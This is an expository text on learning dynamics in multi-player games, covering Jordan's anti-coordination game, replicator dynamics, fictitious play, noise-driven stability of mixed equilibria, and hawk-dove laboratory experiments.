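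Suppose each firm chooses one market with certainty and the firms move one at a time, starting with firms 1 and 2 in North and firm 3 in South. Firm 1 wants to avoid firm 2, so it moves to South, where it shares a market with firm 3. This doesn't hurt firm 1, but firm 3 loses its customers and moves to North. Firm 2 then moves to South to avoid firm 3, and firm 1 wants to move again. Each move gets the mover away from the firm it wants to avoid but puts it in the same market as the firm that wants to avoid it. Exactly one firm wants to move at each point, and after six moves the firms are back where they started.

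### Matching pennies and anti-coordination

Mukherji, Runkle and McCabe (1994) call Jordan's game the three-person matching-pennies game in *An Experimental Study of Learning and Limited Information in Games*, while Toonsi and Shamma call it the Jordan anti-coordination game. In the version in *On Passivity, Reinforcement Learning and Higher-Order Learning in Multi-Agent Finite Games* (2018), player 1 wins by matching player 2, player 2 by matching player 3, and player 3 by not matching player 1.

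Renaming one firm's actions turns one version into the other. Suppose North is called "heads" for firms 1 and 3 but "tails" for firm 2. Firm 1, which wants to choose a different market from firm 2, now wants to match firm 2's face. Firm 2 likewise wants to match firm 3. Firm 3 still wants to differ from firm 1, because their actions have the same names. The pattern changes from "mismatch, mismatch, mismatch" to "match, match, mismatch", but the firms' incentives stay the same.

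Swapping the names of a player's two actions changes whether that player wants to match or mismatch, and does the same for the player who responds to them. The number of mismatchers therefore stays odd or stays even. If it is even, the ring has two pure equilibria, because going around the ring and switching actions at each mismatcher leads back to the starting action. If it is odd, there are none. Jordan's game has three mismatchers or one, depending on the names, and two-player matching pennies has one, so neither game has a pure equilibrium.

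### Why differences spiral outward

Under gradient play each firm responds to its rival as a firm does in the market game, with coupling −1. Near the equilibrium, the deviations therefore follow

dy₁/dt = −y₂, dy₂/dt = −y₃, dy₃/dt = −y₁.

To find the eigenvalues, look for a direction (v₁, v₂, v₃) along which every deviation changes at the same rate λ. The three equations require v₂ = −λv₁, then v₃ = −λv₂ = λ²v₁, and finally −v₁ = λv₃ = λ³v₁. Hence

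λ³ = −1.

The solutions are the three cube roots of −1, namely −1 and 1/2 ± 0.866i, where 0.866 is half the square root of 3.

The root −1 corresponds to equal deviations by all three firms. If they all start at 0.6, they return to 0.5 together, as two firms that start at the same value do in the market game.

The complex pair of eigenvalues determines how the differences between the firms change. Let S be the sum of the three deviations, and let R be the distance of (y₁, y₂, y₃) from the line on which all three are equal. S shrinks as e^(−t) and R grows as e^(t/2). The real part, 1/2, makes R double about every 1.4 units of time. The imaginary part makes the point circle the line about once every 7.26 units, and R grows by a factor of e^(3.63), or about 38, with each full turn.

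Suppose firm 1 starts at 0.51 and the other two at 0.495, so that their deviations from 0.5 sum to zero. The table gives each firm's probability of entering North every sixth of a turn.

| Time | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.510 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| 1.2 | 0.509 | 0.509 | 0.482 |
| 2.4 | 0.483 | 0.534 | 0.483 |
| 3.6 | 0.439 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 4.8 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.612 |
| 6.0 | 0.603 | 0.294 | 0.603 |

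From one row to the next, one firm switches the market it leans towards. Firm 2 switches first, then firm 1, then firm 3, and so on, in the same order as when the firms chose with certainty. Firm 1's small lean towards North pushes firm 3 towards South, which pushes firm 2 towards North, which pushes firm 1 towards South. After one trip round the ring, firm 1's lean has reversed and grown.

The linear equations are exact until t ≈ 6.7, when the projection Π takes effect. After that, play can still settle only at the game's one Nash equilibrium, because the resting points of gradient play are the Nash equilibria. Play can reach that equilibrium only along the line of equal probabilities, so firms that start away from that line never reach it.

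Play that starts near the line can seem to converge for a while. From (0.61, 0.6, 0.6), the common lean towards North is at first about 22 times the distance R, but it shrinks quickly. The lean and R are equal after two units of time, and from then on the spiral dominates.

### Rings of any length

The calculation extends to n players in a ring, each with two actions. If player i responds to the next player with coupling aᵢ, the same substitution gives

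λⁿ = a₁a₂…aₙ,

so the eigenvalues are the n-th roots of the product of the couplings. In the complex plane they lie at equal angles on a circle around 0.

When the product of the couplings is positive, exactly one of its nth roots is real and positive. Some pattern of deviations then grows, without oscillating, towards one of the ring's two pure equilibria. When the product is negative, the number of mismatchers is odd, so the ring has no pure equilibrium. None of the roots is then real and positive, and their largest real part is the radius of the circle times the cosine of 180°/n. With couplings of size 1, this is 0 for two players, 0.5 for three, 0.71 for four and 0.81 for five. Gradient play therefore spirals outward in every ring without a pure equilibrium except two-player matching pennies.

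| Ring | Product of couplings | Eigenvalues | Pure equilibria | Positive real eigenvalue | Outward spiral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair who both mismatch (market game) | 1 | 1, −1 | two | yes | no |
| Matching pennies | −1 | i, −i | none | no | no, play circles |
| Three who mismatch (Jordan's game) | −1 | −1, 0.5 ± 0.866i | none | no | yes |
| Four who mismatch | 1 | 1, −1, i, −i | two | yes | no |

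In rings of five or more players with a positive product, outward spirals also appear, but the positive real root is larger than the real parts of the complex roots, so non-spiraling growth eventually dominates.

*Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* (Czechowski and Piliouras, 2021) simulates a ring of four players in which matchers and mismatchers alternate. Because the ring has two mismatchers, renaming some players' actions turns it into the last row of the table. The simulations use replicator dynamics, whose linear approximation has smaller couplings of the same signs. They show the pattern that the eigenvalues predict, with one repelling direction, one attracting direction and a pair of directions in which play circles. Almost all starting points appear to lead to the pure equilibria. With payoffs of 1 for success and −1 for failure, the players' payoffs sum to 4 at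 the pure equilibria and 0 at the mixed equilibrium.

The size of the payoffs affects the speed but not the growth per turn. If firm 1's payoffs in Jordan's game are 8 times larger, its best replies are the same but its coupling becomes −8, and the eigenvalues are the cube roots of −8, which are −2 and 1 ± 1.73i. The dynamics run twice as fast, and each turn still multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 38. The direction that dies out changes from equal deviations to deviations in the proportions 4 : 1 : 2. Growth per turn is also 38-fold under replicator dynamics with the original payoffs, where each coupling is −1/2 and a turn takes 14.5 units of time.

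### Cycling can pay more than equilibrium

Jordan's game has no pure equilibrium, but the players still gain by leaving the mixed one. If all three firms are in the same market, each earns 0. In each of the six other arrangements, one firm is alone and two of the three earn 1. The expected total payoff is therefore twice the probability that the firms are not all in the same market. At the mixed equilibrium that probability is 3/4, so the expected total is 1.5, compared with 2 at every step of the six-step cycle.

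The gain begins at once. Near the equilibrium, the total payoff works out as

3/2 − (2/3)S² + R²,

and gradient play shrinks S and increases R. The inward and outward motions both raise the total, although at any moment one firm may be losing.

Under replicator dynamics, play comes to follow the six-step cycle ever more closely, as Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995) found in *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*. It stays longer at each successive step. The logarithm of a firm's odds of entering North, ln(x/(1 − x)), changes at rate 1 − 2x′, where x′ is the rival's probability of entering North, so the rate is close to 1 or −1 when the rival is nearly certain to be in one market. A firm that has spent a long time becoming more likely to enter North therefore takes about as long to return to even odds. Tracking all three firms' log odds shows that each step lasts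 about as long as the previous two combined, so the durations grow like the Fibonacci numbers, each about 1.6 times the last.

This is why the average strategies over time do not converge to the equilibrium either. Each step, by the time it ends, takes up about 38 per cent of all the time that has passed, so the averages keep moving. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer prove that the averages approach a closed polygon, the same one that continuous-time fictitious play approaches. Each firm's average payoff to date also keeps moving between about 0.5, just after a spell in its rival's market, and about 0.81, just before the next. In the long run, no firm does worse on average than at the equilibrium.

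Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier*, made the gap much wider by changing one payoff. Three players in a ring each choose heads or tails, and each wants to differ from the previous player. A player who differs earns 1 for showing heads and M for showing tails, where M is at least 1. With M = 1, this is Jordan's game with the players numbered in the opposite direction.

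The only equilibrium has every player showing heads with probability 1/(M + 1), which makes the next player indifferent. Each player's expected payoff is M/(M + 1), so the total is below 3 for any M. When one player differs from the other two, the payoffs are M, 1 and 0 in some order, for a total of M + 1. With M = 7, the total is 2.625 at the equilibrium and 8 on the six-step cycle. With M = 99, the totals are 2.97 and 100. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for M of at least 7, replicator dynamics approaches this cycle from every starting point at which the players randomise, unless all three have the same probability of heads. The total payoff therefore tends to M + 1, the highest possible total.

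The proof has to follow play through different regions, because in the uneven game, unlike in Jordan's, the total payoff does not always rise. As long as the total is at or below its equilibrium level, it rises, unless play is exactly at the equilibrium. Play cannot converge to the equilibrium, since the line of equal probabilities is the only direction that leads in. So the total eventually passes the equilibrium level for good. From then on a different quantity is useful, the product over the three players of xᵢ^M(1 − xᵢ), where xᵢ is player i's probability of heads. Writing W for the total payoff and Q for this product, they show that

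dQ/dt = (M + 1)·Q·(3M/(M + 1) − W).

The last bracket is negative once W exceeds its equilibrium value, so Q falls, and its limit is zero. At least one player must then choose one side of the coin with probability close to 1. The remaining steps show that the point keeps circling, and that at every late time some player is almost sure to show heads and another almost sure to show tails.

The game's price of anarchy is about 3 when M = 7, and because the equilibrium is unique, the ratio is the same for the best equilibrium as for the worst. Yet players who follow replicator dynamics lose nothing compared with the optimum. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that best replies made one at a time lead to the same six outcomes, so the good result does not depend on the details of replicator dynamics. A correlated equilibrium can also reach the optimum, for example if a random signal tells one player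 to show heads and the other two to show tails. The learners get the same total without a signal. Their individual incomes are unsteady, though, because at each step one of them earns nothing, and the steps keep getting longer.

### How irregular can the cycling be?

Learning among three players can be chaotic, never settling into a pattern, but Czechowski and Piliouras prove that this cannot happen in a ring under follow-the-regularised-leader rules. Under these rules, which include replicator dynamics, players keep a running score for each action and shift smoothly towards the one with the higher score. The theorem covers any number of players with two actions each, provided that each player's payoff depends on at most one other player and the game does not split into unconnected parts. Play that stays away from the boundary can then approach only an equilibrium, a repeating cycle, or a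 chain of paths joining equilibria of the dynamics. These are the same possibilities as in a two-dimensional system, where the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem rules out chaos, and the one-way influence in a ring limits play to them in any number of dimensions.

The ring structure matters. Czechowski and Piliouras simulate a game with three players and two actions in which each player's payoff depends on everyone's choices, and replicator dynamics becomes chaotic.

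They also prove a payoff guarantee, whose proof is easy to follow in Jordan's game. As in the market game, a firm that always tosses a fair coin earns 1/2 on average whatever its rival does. The rules in this family are no-regret rules, so in the long run they do at least as well as the coin. Each firm therefore averages at least 1/2, and the total is at least 1.5, the equilibrium total. More generally, they prove that the average total payoff in a two-action ring is at least that of the worst equilibrium, under mild conditions on the payoffs.

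In practice, the players' total payoff can be much higher than the guarantee. In the uneven game with an odd number N of players and a larger payoff p in place of M, almost every starting point appears to lead to a cycle with a total payoff of (p + 1)(N − 1)/2. With five players and p = 3, this total is 8, compared with 3.75 at equilibrium.

### More actions, and a reason to chase

*Nash Equilibrium and Learning Dynamics in Three-Player Matching m-Action Games* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2024) extends the game to any number m of actions. When exactly two of the players X, Y and Z choose the same action, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. The winner gets a, the highest payoff, and the loser gets b, the lowest. A player who chooses an action alone gets c, and if all three choose the same action, each gets ε. One of the paper's examples is a contest for territory among Japanese honeybees, Japanese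 hornets and European honeybees, each of which eliminates one of the others and is eliminated by the third.

Three combinations of payoffs determine how the game behaves:

- α = ε − c, the advantage of all three meeting over being alone;
- β = a − b, the difference between winning and losing;
- γ = a + b − 2c, what two players gain in total by meeting instead of staying apart.

With two actions, γ drops out of the learning equations. Linearising replicator dynamics at the mixed equilibrium gives the eigenvalues α/2 and −α/4 ± 0.433βi. A negative α produces an outward spiral, and β sets how fast it turns. Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2025) describe the roles of α and β in the same way in a shorter version of the work. Setting α = −1 and β = 1 gives the eigenvalues of Jordan's game.

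Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, away from the mixed equilibrium, the sign of α determines how the probability that all three players choose the same action changes. If α is positive, this probability always rises, until the players all settle on one action. If α is zero, it stays constant and play circles. If α is negative, it always falls, and play approaches the six-step cycle. In Jordan's game, the total payoff is twice the probability that the three players do not all choose the same action, so this fall is equivalent to the steady rise in total payoff.

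Jordan's game lies just outside the assumptions of Fujimoto and colleagues. A firm in Jordan's game earns as much alone as beside the firm it harms, so a = c, whereas they require a to be larger. This makes no difference to the learning equations when there are two actions, but it changes the equilibria when there are three. If Jordan's three firms have a third market, each can take a different one, and none gains by moving. In their game, each player would gain by joining the player they beat, so this arrangement is not an equilibrium. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the three players use identical strategies in every equilibrium of their game, and that choosing all actions with equal probability is always an equilibrium. It is the only one when α is negative and γ is zero or negative.

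In their simulations of learning with three actions, play resembles the two-action game when γ is zero. For replicator dynamics, they prove that the sign of α still decides in this case whether the players come together or move apart. When γ is positive, meetings have a positive payoff on average, and the players abandon one action and continue as in the two-action game with the other two. When γ is negative, the players spread out, but if α is positive they may later come together, depending on where they start.

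## Which learning rules leave the mixed equilibrium, and which stay near it

Gradient play leaves the mixed equilibrium of both the market game and Jordan's game, unless every firm starts with the same probability of entering North. Whether other rules leave it or keep the players close to it depends mostly on how sharply players respond to a small gap in payoffs and whether anything, such as forgetting, pulls them back.

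### Replicator dynamics

For a player with two actions, replicator dynamics is

dx₁/dt = x₁(1 − x₁)·g₁,

where g₁ is the payoff in North minus the payoff in South. The gap g₁ depends only on the other players. If firm 1 deviates from a completely mixed equilibrium while the others stay put, g₁ remains zero and firm 1 does not move. The same holds with more actions: all of them earn the same at the equilibrium, so a change in the player's own mixture gives none of them an advantage.

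When the system is linearised at a completely mixed equilibrium, a player's own deviation does not affect that player's motion, so the diagonal entries of the matrix are all zero. The eigenvalues sum to the trace, which is zero, so they cannot all have negative real parts. A completely mixed equilibrium is therefore never exponentially stable under replicator dynamics. Gradient play and many other rules also have a zero trace.

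Under replicator dynamics, the eigenvalues for the two games are half those of gradient play: ±1/2 for the pair, and −1/2 and 0.25 ± 0.43i for the ring. Each game has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, so the linear approximation shows that the equilibrium is unstable. In matching pennies the eigenvalues are ±i/2, and the linear approximation can't rule out a slow return to equilibrium caused by the terms it drops. A return is impossible because the product x₁(1 − x₁)x₂(1 − x₂) stays constant along every path, as differentiating its logarithm shows. Play that starts at (0.6, 0.5) keeps a product of 0.06, so it never converges to the equilibrium, where the product is 0.0625. Arigapudi and colleagues cite Ritzberger and Weibull's general 1995 result that no state in which every action is in use is locally stable under replicator dynamics with several populations.

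With a single population, the rule is dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x), and the equilibrium is stable with eigenvalue −1/2. The share of the population playing each strategy now affects that population's own payoffs, so the diagonal entry of the Jacobian is no longer zero.

### Follow the regularised leader

Replicator dynamics is one of the follow-the-regularised-leader rules, in which players keep a running total of what each action would have earned so far. At every moment, each player plays the mixture x that maximises

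z·x − h(x),

where z is the list of totals, z·x is their average weighted by x, and h is a penalty on mixtures that concentrate on a few actions. Without the penalty, the player would put all the probability on the action with the highest total. If h is the sum of x·ln x over the actions, the mixture follows replicator dynamics. If h is half the sum of squares, the mixture is the list of probabilities nearest to z, and it moves as under gradient play for as long as it stays away from the boundary.

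Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria*, prove that no completely mixed equilibrium, in any finite game, is locally stable under any rule in this family. Their proof tracks volume. In a game with two actions, only a player's *lead* matters, meaning the total for North minus the total for South. Write s₁ for firm 1's lead in Jordan's game. Then

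ds₁/dt = 1 − 2x₂,

and x₂ depends on s₂ alone. No firm's lead appears in the equation for its own rate of change. Now take a small block of starting points in the three-dimensional space of leads and let every point move. The block's volume changes at a rate that depends only on the effect of each lead on its own motion, and all those effects are zero. The block may stretch and bend, but its volume stays the same.

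In Jordan's game under gradient play, for example, the common lean shrinks as e^(−t) near the equilibrium and the spiral grows as e^(t/2) in each of two dimensions, so the product of the three factors is 1.

The mixed equilibrium cannot be locally stable, because a ball of starting leads around it would then have to shrink to a point, and learning preserves the ball's volume. This argument does not rule out stable pure equilibria, since the leads never settle there. As the two firms in the market game separate, firm 1's lead for North rises without limit and firm 2's falls without limit. A block of leads can therefore move off to infinity at constant volume while the corresponding probabilities converge to a corner.

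Flokas and colleagues extend the first result to equilibria in which only some players randomise. They restrict the game to the actions in use, where the equilibrium is completely mixed, and apply the result again. This step assumes that unused actions do strictly worse, as they do in almost all games. Only *strict* equilibria, in which each player has a single best reply, can then be locally stable. Other work had shown that strict equilibria are locally stable under several of these rules, so for those rules, in almost all games, an equilibrium is locally stable exactly when it is strict. Jordan's game has no strict equilibrium, so no rule in the family has a locally stable point there.

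Under the theorem, a mixed equilibrium cannot both keep nearby play close and attract it. In matching pennies under replicator dynamics, play stays close but doesn't converge, because it circles the equilibrium at its original distance. Special paths can still lead to an equilibrium, like the line of equal probabilities in the market game. The theorem applies to continuous time. For finite steps, Flokas and colleagues cite a proof by Bailey and Piliouras that play moves away from the equilibrium in zero-sum games. This is plausible because a straight step along the tangent of a closed loop ends outside the loop.

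### When players see only actions

In all these equations, players respond to one another's exact probabilities, but in a repeated game they see only actions. Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning*, study the consequences in two-player, two-action games whose only equilibrium is completely mixed. These include matching pennies but not the market game, which has pure equilibria.

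A player's regret after t rounds is how much less the player has earned than the best fixed action would have. The strongest guarantee a rule can give against every opponent is that regret grows no faster than √t. Muthukumar and colleagues assume that both players' rules give this guarantee and use only the average of the opponent's past actions. They also assume that in any given round, a higher average always moves the player's probability in the same direction. Under these assumptions, the players' mixed strategies cannot converge to the equilibrium, even though in zero-sum games their averages over time do.

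The cause is chance variation in the opponent's play. Suppose player 2 tosses a fair coin every round. After t rounds, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about √t. Player 1 cannot tell this gap from a real bias, and must respond to gaps of that size to keep the regret guarantee, because some opponent could otherwise exploit the delay. If player 1's log odds of playing heads equal the gap divided by √t, then however late the round, they approximately follow a standard normal distribution. There is therefore about a one-in-three chance that player 1 is playing heads with probability above 0.73 or below 0.27. Dividing by t^0.6 instead would let the mixture settle against such an opponent, but regret could then grow as fast as t^0.6.

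The same conclusion holds for "optimistic" rules, which give extra weight to the latest observation. In zero-sum games, players who use them do converge if they can see each other's exact mixtures.

### Fictitious play and the golden ratio

In fictitious play with two actions, each firm best-replies to whichever action its rival has taken more often, however small the margin. Let c₁ be firm 1's time in North minus its time in South. In continuous time, c₁ rises at rate 1 while firm 1 is in North and falls at rate 1 while it is in South.

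In matching pennies, the rule keeps |c₁| + |c₂| constant, so the point (c₁, c₂) travels round a diamond of fixed size. The players switch at regular intervals forever, and because c₁ and c₂ stay bounded, the frequencies converge to 1/2. *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) describes this pattern in general terms, with strategies that cycle from period to period and never approach equilibrium, although their averages do. In the market game, the firms soon separate unless their records are identical. If both have been in North too often, both choose South until one firm's record balances, and then the other firm returns to North.

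Jordan's game does neither. A stage is the time between one firm's switch and the next. Suppose firm 1 has just switched from North to South, so that c₁ is at its peak and begins to fall. Firm 3, which wants to avoid firm 1, will switch when c₁ reaches zero. The fall takes as long as the rise from zero, which began two stages earlier, when firm 3 last switched. Each stage therefore lasts exactly as long as the previous two together. Under replicator dynamics, this holds only approximately.

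The ratio of successive stage lengths tends to the golden ratio, about 1.618, whatever the lengths of the first two stages. A firm stays in one market for three stages at a time, so each of its stays is about 4.24 times as long as the previous one. Each lap of six stages takes about 18 times as long as the lap before it.

The frequencies follow from these lengths. When firm 1 leaves North, the two latest stages make up 38.2 and 23.6 per cent of elapsed time. So c₁ is 61.8 per cent of the total, and firm 1's share of time in North is (1 + 0.618)/2, or 0.81. By its next switch, this share has fallen to 0.19. When firm 1's share is 0.81, firm 2's is 0.50 and firm 3's is 0.31. That point, the points obtained by rotating these shares around the ring, and their mirror images are the corners of a hexagon that the frequencies trace for ever. This hexagon is the limit cycle of Jordan's 1993 paper,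 and the polygon that Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer found for the averages of replicator dynamics. Stages in the ring lengthen in proportion to elapsed time, so each affects the average as much as the one before, whereas in matching pennies they keep the same length and their effect shrinks.

In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) turn this kind of calculation into a test for any finite game. They write the effect of one lap of a cycle on the players' payoff totals as a matrix. The cycle can be stable under fictitious play only if one eigenvalue of this matrix is greater than 1 and larger in absolute value than all the others. In Jordan's game, that eigenvalue is the factor of about 18, which is the sixth power of the golden ratio.

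They also prove that a cycle is stable under fictitious play exactly when it is stable under replicator dynamics. Once the leads are large, a replicator player is nearly certain to play one action except in a short interval around each switch. Those intervals stay roughly the same length while the stages grow, so the two rules behave more and more alike.

For some games, no calculation is needed to show that a cycle attracts replicator dynamics. Biggar and Papadimitriou draw an arrow from each combination of pure actions to every combination that one player would prefer to move to. They prove that if the arrows form a cycle with no arrow leading out, the cycle attracts replicator dynamics, whatever the sizes of the payoffs. Jordan's six-step cycle has this property, since exactly one firm wants to move at each step. It therefore still attracts when payoffs are unequal, although the golden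 ratio is specific to equal payoffs. Earlier proofs for Jordan's game typically relied on payoffs of 0 and 1 or on symmetry, and the most general covered only the one-parameter family of Kleinberg and colleagues.

Fictitious play can converge to the set of equilibria without settling on any one of them. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) gives an example similar to matching pennies, in which the column player has a third, safe action that always loses 1/4. Any probability between 1/4 and 3/4 is then an equilibrium strategy for the row player. While the row player's frequency is inside that range, the column player takes the safe action. The row player then has no reason to change and repeats the same action until the frequency passes 1/4 or 3/4. Each swing across the range lasts twice as long as all the play before it. Moon proves that for a class of zero-sum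 games no way of breaking ties can make the frequencies converge to a point.

### How noise holds players in place

*Smooth fictitious play* softens the best reply. A player whose payoff gap between North and South is g enters North with probability

L(g/T) = 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)),

where T is the level of noise. When T is close to 0 the player nearly always takes the better action, and when T is large the choice is close to a coin toss. Let x₁ be the frequency with which firm 1 has entered North. One more round moves an average over t rounds by only about 1/t, so it is convenient to measure time on a logarithmic scale, and then

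dx₁/dt = L(g₁/T) − x₁.

In the market game, g₁ = 1 − 2x₂ = −2y₂. The slope of L at zero is 1/(4T) per unit of g, and so near the equilibrium

dy₁/dt = −y₂/(2T) − y₁.

The first term is the gradient-play response divided by 2T. The second term pulls the firm's record back towards its equilibrium value at rate 1. For the same game, if a is an eigenvalue of gradient play, then −1 + a/(2T) is an eigenvalue of smooth fictitious play.

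| Game | Eigenvalues under noise T | Mixed equilibrium stable when |
|---|---|---|
| Market game | −1 ± 1/(2T) | T > 1/2 |
| Jordan's game | −1 − 1/(2T) and −1 + 1/(4T) ± 0.43i/T | T > 1/4 |
| Matching pennies | −1 ± i/(2T) | always |

Noise keeps play near the mixed equilibrium by making players respond weakly to small payoff differences. If firm 2 has entered North 60 per cent of the time, firm 1 expects a payoff 0.2 lower in North than in South. With T = 0.1, firm 1 enters North with probability 0.12, so a deviation of 0.1 from one half produces a much larger deviation in response. With T = 1 the probability is 0.45, so the response is smaller than the original deviation, and the disturbance dies out as the firms react to each other. The ring remains stable under sharper responses than the pair because part of each response rotates the deviations around the ring instead of enlarging them.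 In matching pennies, the whole response rotates the deviations.

A firm whose rival is certain to be in North loses 1 by going there too. It makes this mistake 12 per cent of the time at T = 1/2, the threshold for the pair, and 1.8 per cent of the time at T = 1/4, the threshold for the ring. Learning can therefore stay near the mixed equilibrium in the ring with far fewer mistakes than in the pair.

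Below T = 1/2, the two firms' probabilities move apart gradually as T falls. They settle at about 0.86 and 0.14 when T = 0.4, and at about 0.98 and 0.02 when T = 0.25. In Jordan's game, play starts to cycle when T falls below 1/4. For T between 1/4 and 1/2, the same players would therefore leave the mixed equilibrium of the market game but stay at that of Jordan's game.

The noisy resting point coincides with the Nash equilibrium in these games only because they are symmetric. Suppose again that firm 1 earns 2 when alone in North, so that the equilibrium is (0.5, 0.67). With T = 1, the firms settle at about (0.68, 0.41). Noise makes this point stable, but it is far from the equilibrium.

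### Forgetting and step size

Flokas and colleagues conclude that societies without a pure equilibrium do not stabilise themselves, even under the most effective payoff-seeking rules. Their theorem covers players who add up payoffs for ever. Suppose instead that the totals fade, so that a firm's lead obeys

ds₁/dt = 1 − 2x₂ − αs₁.

Each lead now slows its own growth. In Jordan's game, a block of starting points loses volume at rate 3α, so it can shrink to a point.

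Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, analyse a rule of this kind. It is a slightly simplified form of experience-weighted attraction, which Camerer and Ho proposed as a combination of learning from payoffs and learning from beliefs. Each round, a player reduces the score of each action by a fraction α and adds the latest payoffs. The log odds of choosing one action over the other equal β times the difference in their scores. They call the ratio α/β irrationality, and it corresponds to T. With payoffs of 1 and 0, the central resting point of the market game is stable when α/β ≥ 1/2, the same threshold as for smooth fictitious play. Just below this threshold, it becomes unstable and two stable resting points split off, one for each arrangement of the firms.

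Their rule moves in discrete rounds, however, and this takes away the security of matching pennies. The eigenvalues there are 1 − α ± iβ/2, and in discrete time stability requires them to have size below 1. With α/β = T, the condition becomes

α < 8T²/(1 + 4T²).

At T = 1/4 the equilibrium is stable if players forget less than 40 per cent of their scores each round. At T = 0.1 the limit is under 8 per cent. Slow learning approximates continuous-time learning and settles at the equilibrium, while fast learning overshoots it. Pangallo and colleagues find that fast learning in such games commonly produces repeating cycles or chaos, even with two players and two actions. They assume that players meet many times between updates, so that each sees the other's true probabilities. They report that dropping this assumption in most cases only makes the dynamics noisier.

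### Uneven noise and small samples

Under a common T, the pair needs a high level of noise, which Arigapudi and colleagues call implausible. They find numerically that moderate noise is enough if some people are noisier than others. In an extreme case of the hawk–dove game with g = 0.1, 30 per cent of each population toss a coin and the rest never make mistakes. The coin-tossers alone make 15 per cent of each population hawks. Hawks do better only when fewer than 10 per cent of opponents are hawks, so everyone else plays dove, and a small disturbance gives them no reason to change. The populations reach this state from any starting point.

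Small samples have much the same effect. The sampling rule described earlier is dp₁/dt = w(p₂) − p₁, where w is the share of newcomers who choose the action, so it has the same pull at rate 1 as smooth fictitious play. In the coordination games that Arigapudi and colleagues study, which include the market game and hawk–dove after renaming, w rises from 0 to 1 as p does, so its average slope is 1. If everyone samples the same number of opponents, at least two, the slope has a single peak. The mixed resting state lies near that peak, where the slope is above 1, so disturbances grow. A mixture of small and large samples can produce two peaks, with the resting state in the dip between them.

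In one example, matching on action a is worth 20 to one population and 1/20 to the other, and matching on b is worth 1 to both. In each population, half the players sample three opponents each and the other half sample a thousand each. In one stable state, 77 per cent of the first population and 23 per cent of the second choose a, so 65 per cent of meetings end in a mismatch, compared with about 90 per cent at the mixed Nash equilibrium.

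They also work out when the pure equilibria become unstable. Let the payoffs for matching on a be 5 and 1/5, and let half of each population sample one opponent and half sample five. Suppose everyone plays b except for a small share ε of the second population. Newcomers to the first population see an a with probability ε if they sample one opponent and about 5ε if they sample five. One sighting is enough to persuade them, because a is worth five times as much to them as b. About 3ε of these newcomers therefore choose a. In the second population, a single sighting persuades only the half who sample one opponent, so about 1.5ε of its newcomers choose a. This is more than the original ε, so a spreads. By symmetry, a rare b spreads as well. From every start except the two pure equilibria, play goes to a mixed state in which the share of a is 0.63 in the first population and 0.37 in the second.

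People who rely on small samples would do better if they collected more information. Arigapudi and colleagues give two reasons why they may not learn to do so. A market such as housing has a steady inflow of first-time buyers and sellers, and people tend to trust small samples too much. As field evidence of lasting mismatch, they cite Larsen's study of wholesale used-car auctions, in which bargaining failed in about 35 per cent of cases where the highest bid was below the reserve price. Private information about what the car is worth to each side could also cause such failures, but Larsen attributes only a small part of the loss to it.

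In a variant that Arigapudi and Heller studied in 2024, newcomers compare the payoffs that members of their own population got from a few trials of each action. A mixed state of the hawk–dove game can then be stable even if everyone uses the same small number of trials. Because each newcomer compares two random samples instead of observing one, the response can have two peaks without any difference between people.

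## What people do in these games in the laboratory

Players who respond sharply to payoffs leave the mixed equilibria of the market game and Jordan's game, while noisy or forgetful players may stay. Laboratory experiments can show which description fits people better, most clearly in hawk–dove games. In these games, learning theory predicts that a population will settle at the mixed equilibrium if its members play one another, and leave it if they play only members of a second population.

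### Hawks and doves in continuous time

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, ran this test in eight sessions, seven with twelve students and one with ten. Two doves earned 9 each, two hawks earned nothing, and when a hawk met a dove, the hawk earned 15 and the dove 3. These are the payoffs of the earlier hawk–dove game with g = 2/3, multiplied by 9, so the mixed equilibrium has two-thirds hawks.

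Each session had twenty periods of two minutes. Subjects could switch between hawk and dove at any moment, and their screens showed how fast they were earning. In half of the periods, a subject's payoff depended on the average choice of everyone else in the session, and in the other half it depended only on the choices of the opposite group. The instructions mentioned both arrangements, but subjects never learned which one applied.

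The same people, in the same groups, played both as one population and as two. With one population, the share of hawks reached two-thirds within seconds and stayed there. With two, the groups drifted apart, and by the end of the period the share of hawks was about 60 percentage points higher in one group than in the other. With one population, the gap between the two groups was 23 points, about what chance would produce. If twelve people each play hawk with probability 2/3, the more hawkish half leads by 21 points on average. Separation also raised the total payoff from 55 to 77 per cent of the maximum, although a hawk earns five times as much as a dove at the pure equilibrium.

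The length of play seems to matter. Oprea and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Friedman in 1996, in which people played each game for only ten to sixteen rounds. In its two-population hawk–dove games, play stayed within two players of the mixed equilibrium in 81 per cent of cases and came within one player of the predicted pure equilibrium in only 14 per cent.

Every period in the 2011 experiment began with random actions, so the starting point varied. If one group starts with more than two-thirds hawks and the other with fewer, the first group should become the hawks under any monotone rule. When the start favoured the group that had been more hawkish in the previous period, that group ended up more hawkish again about 90 per cent of the time. When the start favoured the other group, each group was about equally likely to end up more hawkish. The previous period apparently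 affected subjects' choices, and a rule that depends only on current strategies cannot capture this.

Most people deal with members of their own group as well as outsiders. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, gave the other group a weight κ in each subject's payoff and the subject's own group a weight 1 − κ. Near the mixed equilibrium, each group then responds to a weighted average of its own deviation and the other group's. If we choose the units so that the coupling to this average is −1, the gap D between the groups follows

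dD/dt = (2κ − 1)·D.

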